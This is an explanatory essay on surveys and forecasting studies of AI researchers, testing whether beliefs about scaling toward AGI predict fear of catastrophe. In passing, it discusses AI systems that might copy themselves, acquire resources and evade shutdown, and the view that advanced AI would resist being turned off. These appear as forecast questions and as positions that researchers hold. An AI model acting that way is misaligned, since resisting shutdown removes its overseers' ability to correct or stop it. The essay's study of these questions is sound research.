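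Suppose four researchers give four different answers to each of two statements. From most opposed to most in favour, they rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on the first statement and 2, 1, 3, 4 on the second. With *d* as the difference between a person's two ranks and *n* as the number of people, the coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8

The coefficient is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other. In the real survey, hundreds of people share a few possible answers, so tied people get the average of the ranks they occupy, and the coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. People who declined to take a side went in the middle of the order, and leaving them out gave nearly identical results.

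Among respondents who thought AGI should be a priority for the field, 74% also saw recent models as steps toward it, compared with 37% of those who didn't think it should be a priority. If every answer is reduced to yes or no, the correlation between the two views is about 0.37. A correlation of that size is easy to see in a group, but it doesn't reliably predict an individual's views.

The strongest correlation between statements from different parts of the survey was +0.43, between "the field focuses too much on scale" and "private firms have too much influence". Michael and colleagues suggest that some researchers object to industry's influence because companies lead research that needs enormous computing power. On its face, this supports the commercial part of the hypothesis, since people who were unhappy with the focus on scale also tended to be unhappy with companies' influence.

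Working in industry explains little of the 0.43 correlation between the two answers. In academia 82% thought firms had too much influence, against 58% in industry, but the correlation between working in industry and that answer was only −0.25. The correlation between working in industry and answering "too much focus on scale" was no stronger than 0.19, since it is not among the ten largest demographic correlations listed in the paper. Even at 0.19, adjusting for industry employment would lower the 0.43 only to about 0.40.

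A better objection is that "too much focus on scale" may not measure a belief about the path to AGI. It also correlated at +0.38 with concern about the carbon footprint of large models, and that concern correlated at +0.35 with the view that firms have too much influence. All three answers could come from a dislike of expensive corporate research, which a person can have while fully expecting the research to succeed. The statement that scaling will be *enough* is closer to a belief about the path, and its correlation with views about firms wasn't among the 20 largest.

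The second-strongest correlation, at +0.42, was between thinking that text-only models could understand language and thinking that recent models were steps toward AGI. People who thought text-only models could understand language were also more likely to think that scaling would be enough (+0.30) and less likely to think that linguistic structure was necessary (−0.38). These technical beliefs were therefore related to each other, but the correlations don't show whether they predict views on safety, openness or commercialization.

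### Scaling and catastrophe

If the hypothesis is right, researchers' technical beliefs should correlate with their stances. Three of the survey's statements express technical beliefs (scaling is enough, the field focuses too much on scale, text-only models could understand), and three express stances (catastrophe is plausible, releasing easily misused systems is unethical, governments should regulate). None of the nine pairings of a belief with a stance is among the 20 largest correlations between different parts of the survey, out of 417 possible pairs. The statements on catastrophe and regulation don't appear in those 20 at all.

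The smallest correlation in the list is 0.28, so each of the nine must lie between −0.28 and +0.28. The paper shows the full set only as a grid of coloured squares without numbers. With this many respondents, any correlation above 0.11 or below −0.11 would be statistically significant, so some of the nine could be real but modest.

A modest correlation can still reflect a big difference between groups. Among respondents who expected NLP to have a good effect on the world in future, 32% thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who didn't. This pair isn't in the top 20 either, partly because 87% expected a good effect, and lopsided answers limit how large a correlation can get. The same limit applies to the scaling statement. Even if all of the 17% who agreed with it had thought a catastrophe plausible, the correlation between the two yes-or-no answers would have been only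 about 0.60.

So the survey rules out a strong link between belief in scaling and fear of catastrophe, but its results are consistent with either a weak link or none. Researchers could reason well and still show only a weak link, as in the invented example with six researchers.

The list of 20 covers only pairs of statements from different parts of the survey, so it leaves out one relevant pair, "recent models are steps toward AGI" and "a catastrophe is plausible", which were in the same part. Michael and colleagues report that all the views in that part were positively correlated with one another, but give no figure for this pair. Researchers who saw progress toward AGI were therefore somewhat more likely to think a catastrophe plausible, as the argument from nearness predicts.

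The only entry in the list about release points away from the hypothesis. People who wanted more insights from fields such as linguistics and cognitive science were more likely to call the release of easily misused systems unethical (+0.28) and less likely to think that text-only models could understand language (−0.30). Two such correlations don't determine a third, so people who doubted language models weren't necessarily more cautious about release. But there is no sign here that doubters favoured openness, which is what the hypothesis predicts.

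The differences between men and women also fit the hypothesis poorly, because women were on average more doubtful about language models but more worried and more cautious. Only 37% of women thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 58% of men. 74% of women thought it unethical to release easily misused systems, compared with 53% of men, and 46% of women thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 36% of all respondents. These are averages, so they can't show whether the women who doubted language models were the same women who worried.

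### Do the views form camps?

Correlations compare two statements at a time, so Michael and colleagues used principal component analysis to look for larger patterns. The method gives each respondent a score by multiplying each answer by a weight and adding up the results. The first component is the set of weights that spreads these scores out the most. The second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

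The researchers coded answers from −1 for "disagree" to +1 for "agree" and included demographic data, for 101 features in total. The first component begins like this:

score = 0.36 × (text-only models could understand) + 0.29 × (models that also use images or sensor data could understand) − 0.29 × (carbon footprint is a major concern) − 0.28 × (too much focus on scale) − 0.26 × (linguistic structure is necessary) + …

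A person who fully agrees with the first two statements and fully disagrees with the other three gets 1.48 from these five terms, and a person with the opposite views gets −1.48. The researchers named the components informally after the statements with the largest weights.

| Component | Share of variation | Views that go together, largest weight first |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalism | 11.7% | Text-only models could understand language; so could models with other data; carbon footprint isn't a major concern; there isn't too much focus on scale; linguistic structure isn't necessary |
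| Concern about fast progress | 5.5% | AGI should be a priority; recent models are steps toward AGI; releasing easily misused systems is unethical; carbon footprint is a major concern; AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did |
| Deep learning pessimism | 5.2% | Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track; so is most research on interpreting black-box models; most NLP research has dubious scientific value; a catastrophe is plausible; NLP's future effect won't be good |

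The method always produces uncorrelated components, so little can be concluded from scaling and concern about progress being separate components. The views that share a component are more informative. If the hypothesis described the main division in the field, the first component would combine belief in scaling with fear of catastrophe and caution about release, but neither fear of catastrophe nor caution about release is among its five largest weights. Enthusiasm for large models instead went with a lack of concern about their carbon footprint.

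The second component gives the hypothesis more support. It combines the belief that recent models are steps toward AGI with opposition to releasing systems that are easy to misuse. But none of its main statements is about whether scaling is enough. Researchers who took AGI seriously seem to have been more cautious, but a researcher could take AGI seriously and still expect it to need new ideas.

The belief that a catastrophe is plausible has one of its larger weights, 0.25, in the third component, alongside a low opinion of the field's research. This could reflect general pessimism. It could also reflect the argument from opacity, since someone who thinks research on explaining and interpreting models is on the wrong track has reason to doubt that anyone will understand these systems in time. Either way, the result fits poorly with the hypothesis that the critics dismiss the danger.

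All of these components are small, and the researchers needed 34 of them to account for 80% of the variation. They describe a "language model optimist" and a "language model pessimist" position, but warn that "individuals cannot be cleanly split into these camps". They also caution that answers may partly reflect which side a respondent identifies with. That would tend to make the camps look more distinct than the underlying beliefs are. Even so, the scaling component explains only about 12% of the variation.

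## Surveys since 2024

The 2022 survey covered one branch of AI and ended months before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers across the field have since answered larger surveys, but few survey teams compared respondents' beliefs about AGI with their views on its dangers. Of the two surveys that come closest, one measured whether researchers think AGI is inevitable, and the other measured whether they think existing methods can produce it.

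### Belief that AGI is inevitable

A team at University College London (UCL) ran the larger survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports the results. The team invited 99,516 randomly selected authors of AI papers and analysed completed questionnaires from 4,260 of them (4.3%). The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organizations.

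Among these researchers, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The statement measures whether they think some path will eventually succeed, but not which one. LeCun, who expects human-level AI fairly soon but not from language models, could agree with it as readily as Amodei. Someone who thinks scaling would work but that governments will stop it could disagree. The statement also gives no date, and the team did not define AGI.

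The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting the answers by hand. Among people who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment (the problem of making AI pursue human values), compared with 1% of non-believers. Hype was the main worry for 2% of believers and 10% of non-believers. This gap on hype nearly restates the belief itself, since anyone who thinks AGI may never come will regard talk of its arrival as exaggerated.

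The gap on existential risk is too large to be due to chance in sampling. If the people who answered the open question were divided about AGI in the same way as the whole sample, about 95 believers named existential risk, while a rate of 1% would have produced about 19. But so few people named it that the correlation with belief in AGI is only about 0.1. A researcher's belief that AGI is inevitable therefore barely predicts whether existential risk is their main worry.

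Believers were also much more likely than other researchers to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This result and the one on fear may concern different people, since about 95% of believers named some other worry, but one person can also hold both views. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), as summarized by O'Donovan and colleagues, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, at 40.9%, rated both as high, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were mainly positive and 9.5% were skeptical. A researcher who takes AGI seriously may expect more good and more harm from it than a colleague who doesn't, and could then reasonably favor either faster or slower development.

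On openness and commercialization, O'Donovan and colleagues report only the totals. Most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, a term the team also left undefined, and most thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. Only 24% of respondents denied that AGI is inevitable, so if more than 50% wanted open models, more than half of those supporters thought AGI was inevitable or were undecided.

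Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers to several of these questions. Karanam reports that existential risk was the main worry of about 3% of each group. 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers thought companies should need explicit permission from creators before training on their work. However, industry researchers were more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

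### Belief that existing methods can produce AGI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about something much closer to a path belief. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), including "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI". Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Only 27% agreed with the statement. These are the average ratings by profession:

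| Statement, shortened | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

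Safety researchers had the most faith in existing methods and were by far the most worried. This is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it, because the figures are averages for professions and the hypothesis is about individuals.

In a hypothetical sample, ten safety researchers all fear a catastrophe and ten academics do not. Six of the safety researchers and three of the academics think existing methods can produce AGI. Across all twenty, the correlation between the technical belief and the fear is about 0.30. Within each group there is no relation, because everyone has the same level of fear. There would be no reason to expect an academic who came to believe in existing methods to become afraid. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring individual relations from group averages the ecological fallacy.

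Field also looked at individuals' answers, and drew a network connecting statements whose answers had a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25. The statement about existing methods isn't in the network. The group averages are compatible with that. If people's views on existing methods were unrelated to whether they thought the risks overstated within each of the three professions, the differences between the professions would produce an overall correlation of only about −0.13, because safety researchers were such a small part of the sample.

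The omission is still only suggestive, because the network also leaves out "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", even though Field describes answers to that statement as highly correlated with other beliefs. A moderate relation between beliefs about the path to AGI and concern could therefore have gone unreported.

The safety researchers' averages are also based on very few people, almost certainly seven, since each of the nine averages is a whole number divided by seven (3.57, for example, is 25/7). If one of the seven had answered 1 instead of 5 on existing methods, the average would have fallen to 3.0. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had attended the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey, so they may have picked up their views from one another.

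The statements that did go together were mostly about agency and control. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that we could turn them off and that the risks were overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view and contrasts it with the "uncontrollable agent" view that advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation. These views were also related to how soon people wanted AGI. The statement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI got an average rating of 3.4 from people who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 from people who never wanted it. So researchers' fears seem to depend more on what they think an AGI would be like than on how they expect it to be built.

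About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 73% did not agree that existing methods can produce AGI. Because the same people rated every statement and these figures add up to 150%, at least 50% of respondents must be in both groups. That is at least about 65% of those who agreed that researchers should be concerned. However, some of the 73% were neutral about existing methods, and people can easily agree that researchers "should be concerned" without being very afraid.

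Respondents' comments show that doubt about current methods can lead people either to dismiss warnings of catastrophe or to defend them. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

Field attributes the disagreement to many skeptics not knowing the arguments. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the term, which refers to the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as survival. Respondents who were more familiar with the idea were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already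 worry have more reason to read about safety. Field also had respondents read one of four short texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, and no text had a clearly different effect from the others. This result doesn't support Field's explanation, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

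### Doubt about scaling and the control of AGI

The most widely quoted figure on scaling comes from a survey for AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research. About 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) presented this as evidence that most academics in the field shared LeCun's view. They agreed with him about scaling, but that doesn't mean they shared his lack of concern about extinction.

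Of the 475 respondents, 67% were from academia and about 20% were students. They chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If AGI's figure was between those two, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in AGI to choose it.

According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84% of respondents also thought neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. AAAI found that about 62% of those who chose the reasoning topic thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. If opacity is a reason to fear AGI, people who expect it to have a readable symbolic component should fear it less, but AAAI's published totals don't show whether they did.

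The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that about 70% of respondents opposed pausing AGI research until safety mechanisms were in place, while 82% thought that any AGI developed by a private company should be under public control. O'Donovan and colleagues add that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

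If the same people answered all of these questions, at least 58% both doubted scaling and wanted public control of privately developed AGI (76 + 82 − 100), and at least 46% both doubted scaling and opposed a pause. Most doubters therefore wanted research to continue, and most didn't want companies to control the result. This combination doesn't clearly fit either side of the hypothesis. Doubters may have opposed a pause because they saw little danger, but according to RTInsights, some respondents thought a halt would be unenforceable, which even very worried people can believe.

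These totals can't show whether doubters and believers differed on public control. Between 76% and 100% of doubters must have wanted it, but the share among everyone else could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

### How far doubt and fear must overlap

The best-known figures on extinction come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term future of AI. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and published the full results in 2025. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

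AAAI counted people who doubt scaling, and AI Impacts counted people who see a substantial risk. Suppose for the moment that both results describe a single population. The share of people who hold both views can't be larger than the smaller of the two groups, and it can't be smaller than the amount by which the two groups together exceed 100%:

76% + 38% − 100% = 14% ≤ share holding both views ≤ 38%

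If the worried group is 51%, the range is 27% to 51%. The table shows how much the population could differ within the first range. "Believers" here means the 24% who did not say scaling was unlikely to succeed.

| Case | Believers who see the risk | Doubters who see the risk | Correlation between belief in scaling and seeing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every believer sees the risk | 100% | 18% | +0.72 |
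| The views are unrelated | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| No believer sees the risk | 0% | 50% | −0.44 |

The totals are therefore compatible with a strong correlation in the direction the hypothesis predicts, no correlation, or a moderate correlation in the opposite direction. They rule out the idea that only believers in scaling are worried. Even if every believer is worried, more than a third of the worried people (14 of the 38 in every hundred) doubt scaling. The 2022 survey led to the same conclusion about researchers in language processing.

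The weak point of this argument is its assumption that both surveys sampled the same population. AAAI surveyed its own community in 2024 or 2025, while AI Impacts surveyed published authors in 2023. If only 60% of AI Impacts' respondents doubted scaling, it is possible that none of them held both views. Field's results make such a low figure less likely. Most of the people Field invited were authors at NeurIPS, one of the conferences AI Impacts used, and 73% of Field's respondents did not agree that existing methods can produce AGI. But that 73% includes people who were neutral, so a figure as low as 60% is still possible.

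Stuart Russell seems to be one example of the overlap. TechSpot quotes his criticism of the vast investments in scaling, and he co-chaired the ethics and safety chapter of AAAI's report. That chapter presents the argument that people would probably fail to specify an advanced AI's objectives correctly and then be unable to stop it from pursuing the wrong ones.

### Timing and risk among safety leaders

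According to the argument from nearness, people who expect AGI sooner should be more worried. A poll from February 2026 tests this directly, though in an unusual group of 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the study of existential risk. They estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving. The poll defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical work.

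The median estimate of the risk was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median date for AGI was 2033. People who expected AGI sooner tended to estimate a higher risk, with a correlation of −0.25 between the year and the risk. In a linear fit, expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in estimated risk. With 59 people, the correlation narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

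There are two reasons not to expect a stronger relation here. Everyone's date for AGI fell between 2027 and 2045, and a correlation is usually weaker when the answers vary little. The question about risk also ran to 2100, so even the latest date left more than half a century for a catastrophe. An early date could still raise the risk by leaving less time to prepare, but it would hardly change the chance that AGI arrives before 2100.

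Respondents' priorities seemed to vary with when they expected AGI. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. The group as a whole showed more support for extra work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Someone who fears this has a reason to favour wider access to models, even if they think existential risk is high.

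The 25% median is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. People who think AGI is far away or harmless rarely choose careers in preventing AI catastrophes, so few of them would have been at the meeting. Critics of the poll added that the organizers had invited people who shared a particular outlook and had recommended reading that supported it. The organizers replied that a meeting about existential risk would attract such people anyway, and that many respondents had probably answered before doing the reading.

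### The dispute over wording and response rates

AI Impacts and the UCL team seem to have reached opposite conclusions. In the AI Impacts survey, at least 38% of researchers gave a 10% chance or more to an outcome as bad as extinction, while only about 3% in the UCL survey named existential risk as their greatest worry. Karanam calls the UCL figure a clear corrective to media hype about extinction.

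The two figures are compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance but spends more time worrying about misinformation belongs to the 38% and not to the 3%. The UCL question measures which worry comes first to mind, and each person could name only one. The survey also counted closely related answers separately. Alignment and control made up 4.0% of answers, and the loss of human agency or meaning made up 1.0%. Some answers received more than one label, so the three groups together make up at most 8.4%.

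O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts survey on other grounds. They say it treated researchers as having special knowledge of the future, that asking for a probability hides how uncertain people are, and that the organization behind it focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts' own results support part of this criticism. Its respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance of full automation of every occupation only by 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording.

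Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, has replied to critics on response bias by arguing that the invitations revealed little about the content and that participants were paid, so people with strong views about extinction had no special reason to take part. She and the other organizers accept that AI researchers aren't known to be good forecasters, but they argue that society has to rely on somebody's educated guesses and that people who know the technology can improve them.

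The reply on response bias is reasonable but not conclusive, because about 85% of the people AI Impacts invited didn't take part. Authors from the four venues added in 2023 gave answers similar to those of authors from the original two. That suggests the choice of conference doesn't affect the results much, but it doesn't show what the people who didn't respond think. The UCL team had a lower response rate and has its own point of view. In its paper, it criticizes the field of AI safety for prioritizing speculative risks over immediate ones.

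Researchers' decisions about whether to answer a survey can distort the correlations it finds. Suppose that belief in AGI and fear of catastrophe are unrelated, and that half of all researchers hold each view. Suppose also that 4% of those who hold neither view respond, compared with 10% of everyone else, because people with strong opinions about AI are more willing to share them. Among respondents, the correlation between the two views will be about −0.21. The same bias would make a real positive relation look weaker than it is. These numbers are invented, but response rates in this field are low enough to allow such an effect, so a correlation near zero is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it would be in a random sample of the same size.

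All of this fieldwork also predates the mathematical results of the summer and autumn of 2026. The UCL team had finished collecting answers before OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in September 2024, and AAAI published its report in March 2025. The safety leaders, the most recent group, answered in February 2026. Opinions in this field can change quickly. Between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts found a 13-year drop in the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task.

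The 76% figure for researchers who doubted scaling is probably the most outdated, because "current approaches" could now include long reinforcement learning and large teams of agents. A researcher who has stopped doubting current approaches since early 2025 may have changed their mind about scaling, or may be describing a different set of methods.

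## Interviews and forecasting studies

Surveys can show that two views are correlated, but rarely whether people hold one because of the other. Some researchers have therefore asked people to explain their views on AI risk at length, or to say in advance what would change their minds.

### Reasons given in interviews

Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 at random from those who had submitted papers to the NeurIPS or ICML conferences in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes the interviews as paid, loosely scripted and 40 to 60 minutes long. They focused on how the researchers responded to arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, according to the announcement of the *“AI Risk Discussions” website*. Field later drew survey questions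 from these interviews.

Gates did not mention AI safety in the invitation, but few people replied, and Gates acknowledges that this biased the sample. Counting the objections raised may also understate how many researchers hold each one, because some objections may never come up in a loosely scripted interview.

A researcher's lack of worry about AI may also not depend on the reason they give for it. Suppose they say that AI isn't dangerous because current methods won't lead to AGI. If they became convinced that current methods would, they might start to worry, or they might argue instead that people could turn the system off. To find out which, an interviewer has to ask how worried they would be if current methods did lead to AGI.

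### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked many conditional questions of this kind in April and May 2023. In a tournament it held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, a gap that months of discussion had hardly narrowed.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Because the organizers chose people for their disagreement, the study can't show how common either view is.

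The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls in which each person had to summarize the other's position. By the end, both groups could state the other side's main arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their remaining disagreement.

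| Question | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm from AI between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm from AI between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Severe harm from AI at some point in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
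| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because of how governments and the public were responding to AI, not because of the skeptics' arguments.

"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction, or a collapse that left the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. It didn't cover a future in which most people survive but permanently lose control to AI. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary objected to the emphasis on extinction, which they thought was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

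### How the study measured a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. The participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on 37 of them, nearly all about whether an event would happen by 2030. For each event, they estimated its probability and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The organizers then calculated the implied risk if it didn't happen.

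Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would then raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate has to be 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. The value of the crux is the average size of her change of mind:

value = P(yes) × D(risk if yes, risk now) + P(no) × D(risk if no, risk now)

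D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

D measures how far a new probability *q* is from an old probability *p*. It is zero if they are equal, and its logarithms give a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more weight than its size in percentage points would suggest. With base-10 logarithms, Alice's crux has a value of 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217, so the crux is about 2% as valuable.

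That made it a relatively good crux by the study's standards. Each person's single best question was worth 5.3% of the oracle for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic. Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most valuable to each group on average were about its allies changing their minds. Skeptics would learn most from seeing superforecasters become worried, and concerned participants from seeing well-known safety researchers become less worried.

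A second measure estimated how much an answer would narrow the gap between two people. The best question by this measure was whether METR, a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would find by 2030 that AI could plan how to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. One typical pair estimated the risk at 0.2% and 22.9%. A "yes" would widen their gap from 22.7 to about 30 percentage points, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. They thought "no" more likely, so they could expect the gap to shrink by about one point, or 5% of their disagreement. Most of that change would come from the more worried person lowering their estimate.

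None of the 37 questions was about which methods would lead to AGI. The closest were about robots that can assemble a complicated model car, a sudden hundredfold gain in efficiency and an AI that writes better AI without being asked, and any of these could happen by more than one path. The 5% figure therefore doesn't measure how much a crux about the path would have been worth. Participants could suggest such cruxes, so the absence of one from the final list is weak evidence that they didn't consider it decisive. The evidence is weak because it is hard to write a question about the path to AGI that will have a clear answer by 2030.

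### Arguments about the path

Many skeptics in the discussions thought that an AI capable of causing extinction would require fundamental breakthroughs. "Gus" (all names are aliases) doubted that scaling up existing models would produce an AI with independent agency, so didn't consider superintelligence inevitable by 2100. Concerned participants replied that developers might build such systems by extending and combining existing methods.

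Yet "Ume", who was in the concerned group, also thought that more computing power alone wouldn't be enough, and expected a clever combination of known ingredients to work. The two disagreed about how much was missing, but they would have given the same answer to a survey question about whether scaling is sufficient.

The skeptic "Eve" found language models reassuring, calling them "models of language, not digital hyperhumanoid Machiavellis working to their own end". Another skeptic expected a vastly superintelligent AI to take power, but thought it would have human values because developers would train it on data about people. "Stella", from the concerned group, answered that a system can imitate human behavior without the mental processes behind it, and may then behave very differently in new situations. Expecting AI to develop from human data reassured these skeptics, which is the opposite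 of what the hypothesis predicts but fits Byrnes's argument that an AI that doesn't learn by imitation would be more dangerous.

Two other skeptics expected AI to make only limited gains from reading text, and said they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data as people do. This is close to LeCun's view of the path to AGI. Success with world models would give these skeptics a reason to expect powerful AI sooner.

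### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organizers asked about any severe harm, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group's median probability of such harm within a thousand years was 40%, and the skeptics' was 30%.

Extending the deadline explains only part of this. The final medians differed by a factor of about 170 for existential catastrophe by 2100, but by a factor of less than five for severe harm by 2100. Most of the gap, measured as a ratio, therefore closed when the question covered more kinds of harm. The longer period then reduced the factor to 1.3. The skeptics thought that killing nearly everyone would be very hard, which is an argument about human resilience, not about how developers build AI.

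Both the skeptics and the concerned group gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of existing by 2100. The study defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. If the whole risk of catastrophe came from such systems, the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI would be roughly 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group. The groups' disagreement about total risk would then come from how dangerous they thought powerful AI would be, since they agreed on how likely it was to exist.

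Dividing one median by another gives only a rough guide, and beliefs about the path to AGI could still play a role. Skeptics expected a long delay between powerful AI and AI that surpasses people at everything that matters, partly because they thought new ideas were needed. They also cited slow progress in robotics, slow adoption by businesses and a long tail of important tasks that only people can do, and someone could hold these three reasons without believing that new ideas are needed.

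### Why experts expected slow progress in mathematics

The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected forecasts and written explanations since June 2025 from computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and people from industry. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI laboratory leaders.

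One forecasting question shows how a belief about the path to AGI can shape a forecast. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for these seven famous mathematical problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Estimates for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

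The forecasters' explanations confirm that the path mattered to many of them. Those with low forecasts often argued that current language models fundamentally could not do such work, and several called for entirely new architectures, such as hybrids of neural and symbolic methods. Most of those with high forecasts thought gradual improvements to language models would be enough, especially with help from mathematicians and tools such as the proof checker Lean.

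Forecasters could give low probabilities for reasons other than doubt about language models. Some noted that the prize rules require at least a two-year wait after publication, which they thought almost ruled out the early dates. Others read "substantially assist" strictly. Many relied on the historical record of one solution in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one solution between September 2025 and the end of 2027 is 1 − e^(−2.3/25), or about 9%, and the chance by the end of 2030 is about 19%. These are almost exactly the median forecasts, so someone with no opinion about language models could have reached them by assuming only that mathematicians would use AI in any solution.

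In April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted a greater impact from AI than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the next wave, which ended on 10 June, both groups thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Many questions in that wave specified a scenario for AI progress, to help estimate how much risk fast progress adds, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). This is useful for studying how the nearness of AGI affects views on risk, but it doesn't test whether the method of reaching AGI matters.

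### What the proofs of 2026 settle

Both of those waves ended before the year's most important mathematical results. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that in September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Both are Millennium Prize Problems, and both were solved before the earliest date in LEAP's question, to which the median expert had given a 10% chance. The prizes will take longer to award, but the forecasters who thought AI couldn't do the mathematics were wrong.

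Forecasters with high estimates had even picked out the right problem. Many cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and would do so within a year or a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, but the solution took 20 months and came from a different company.

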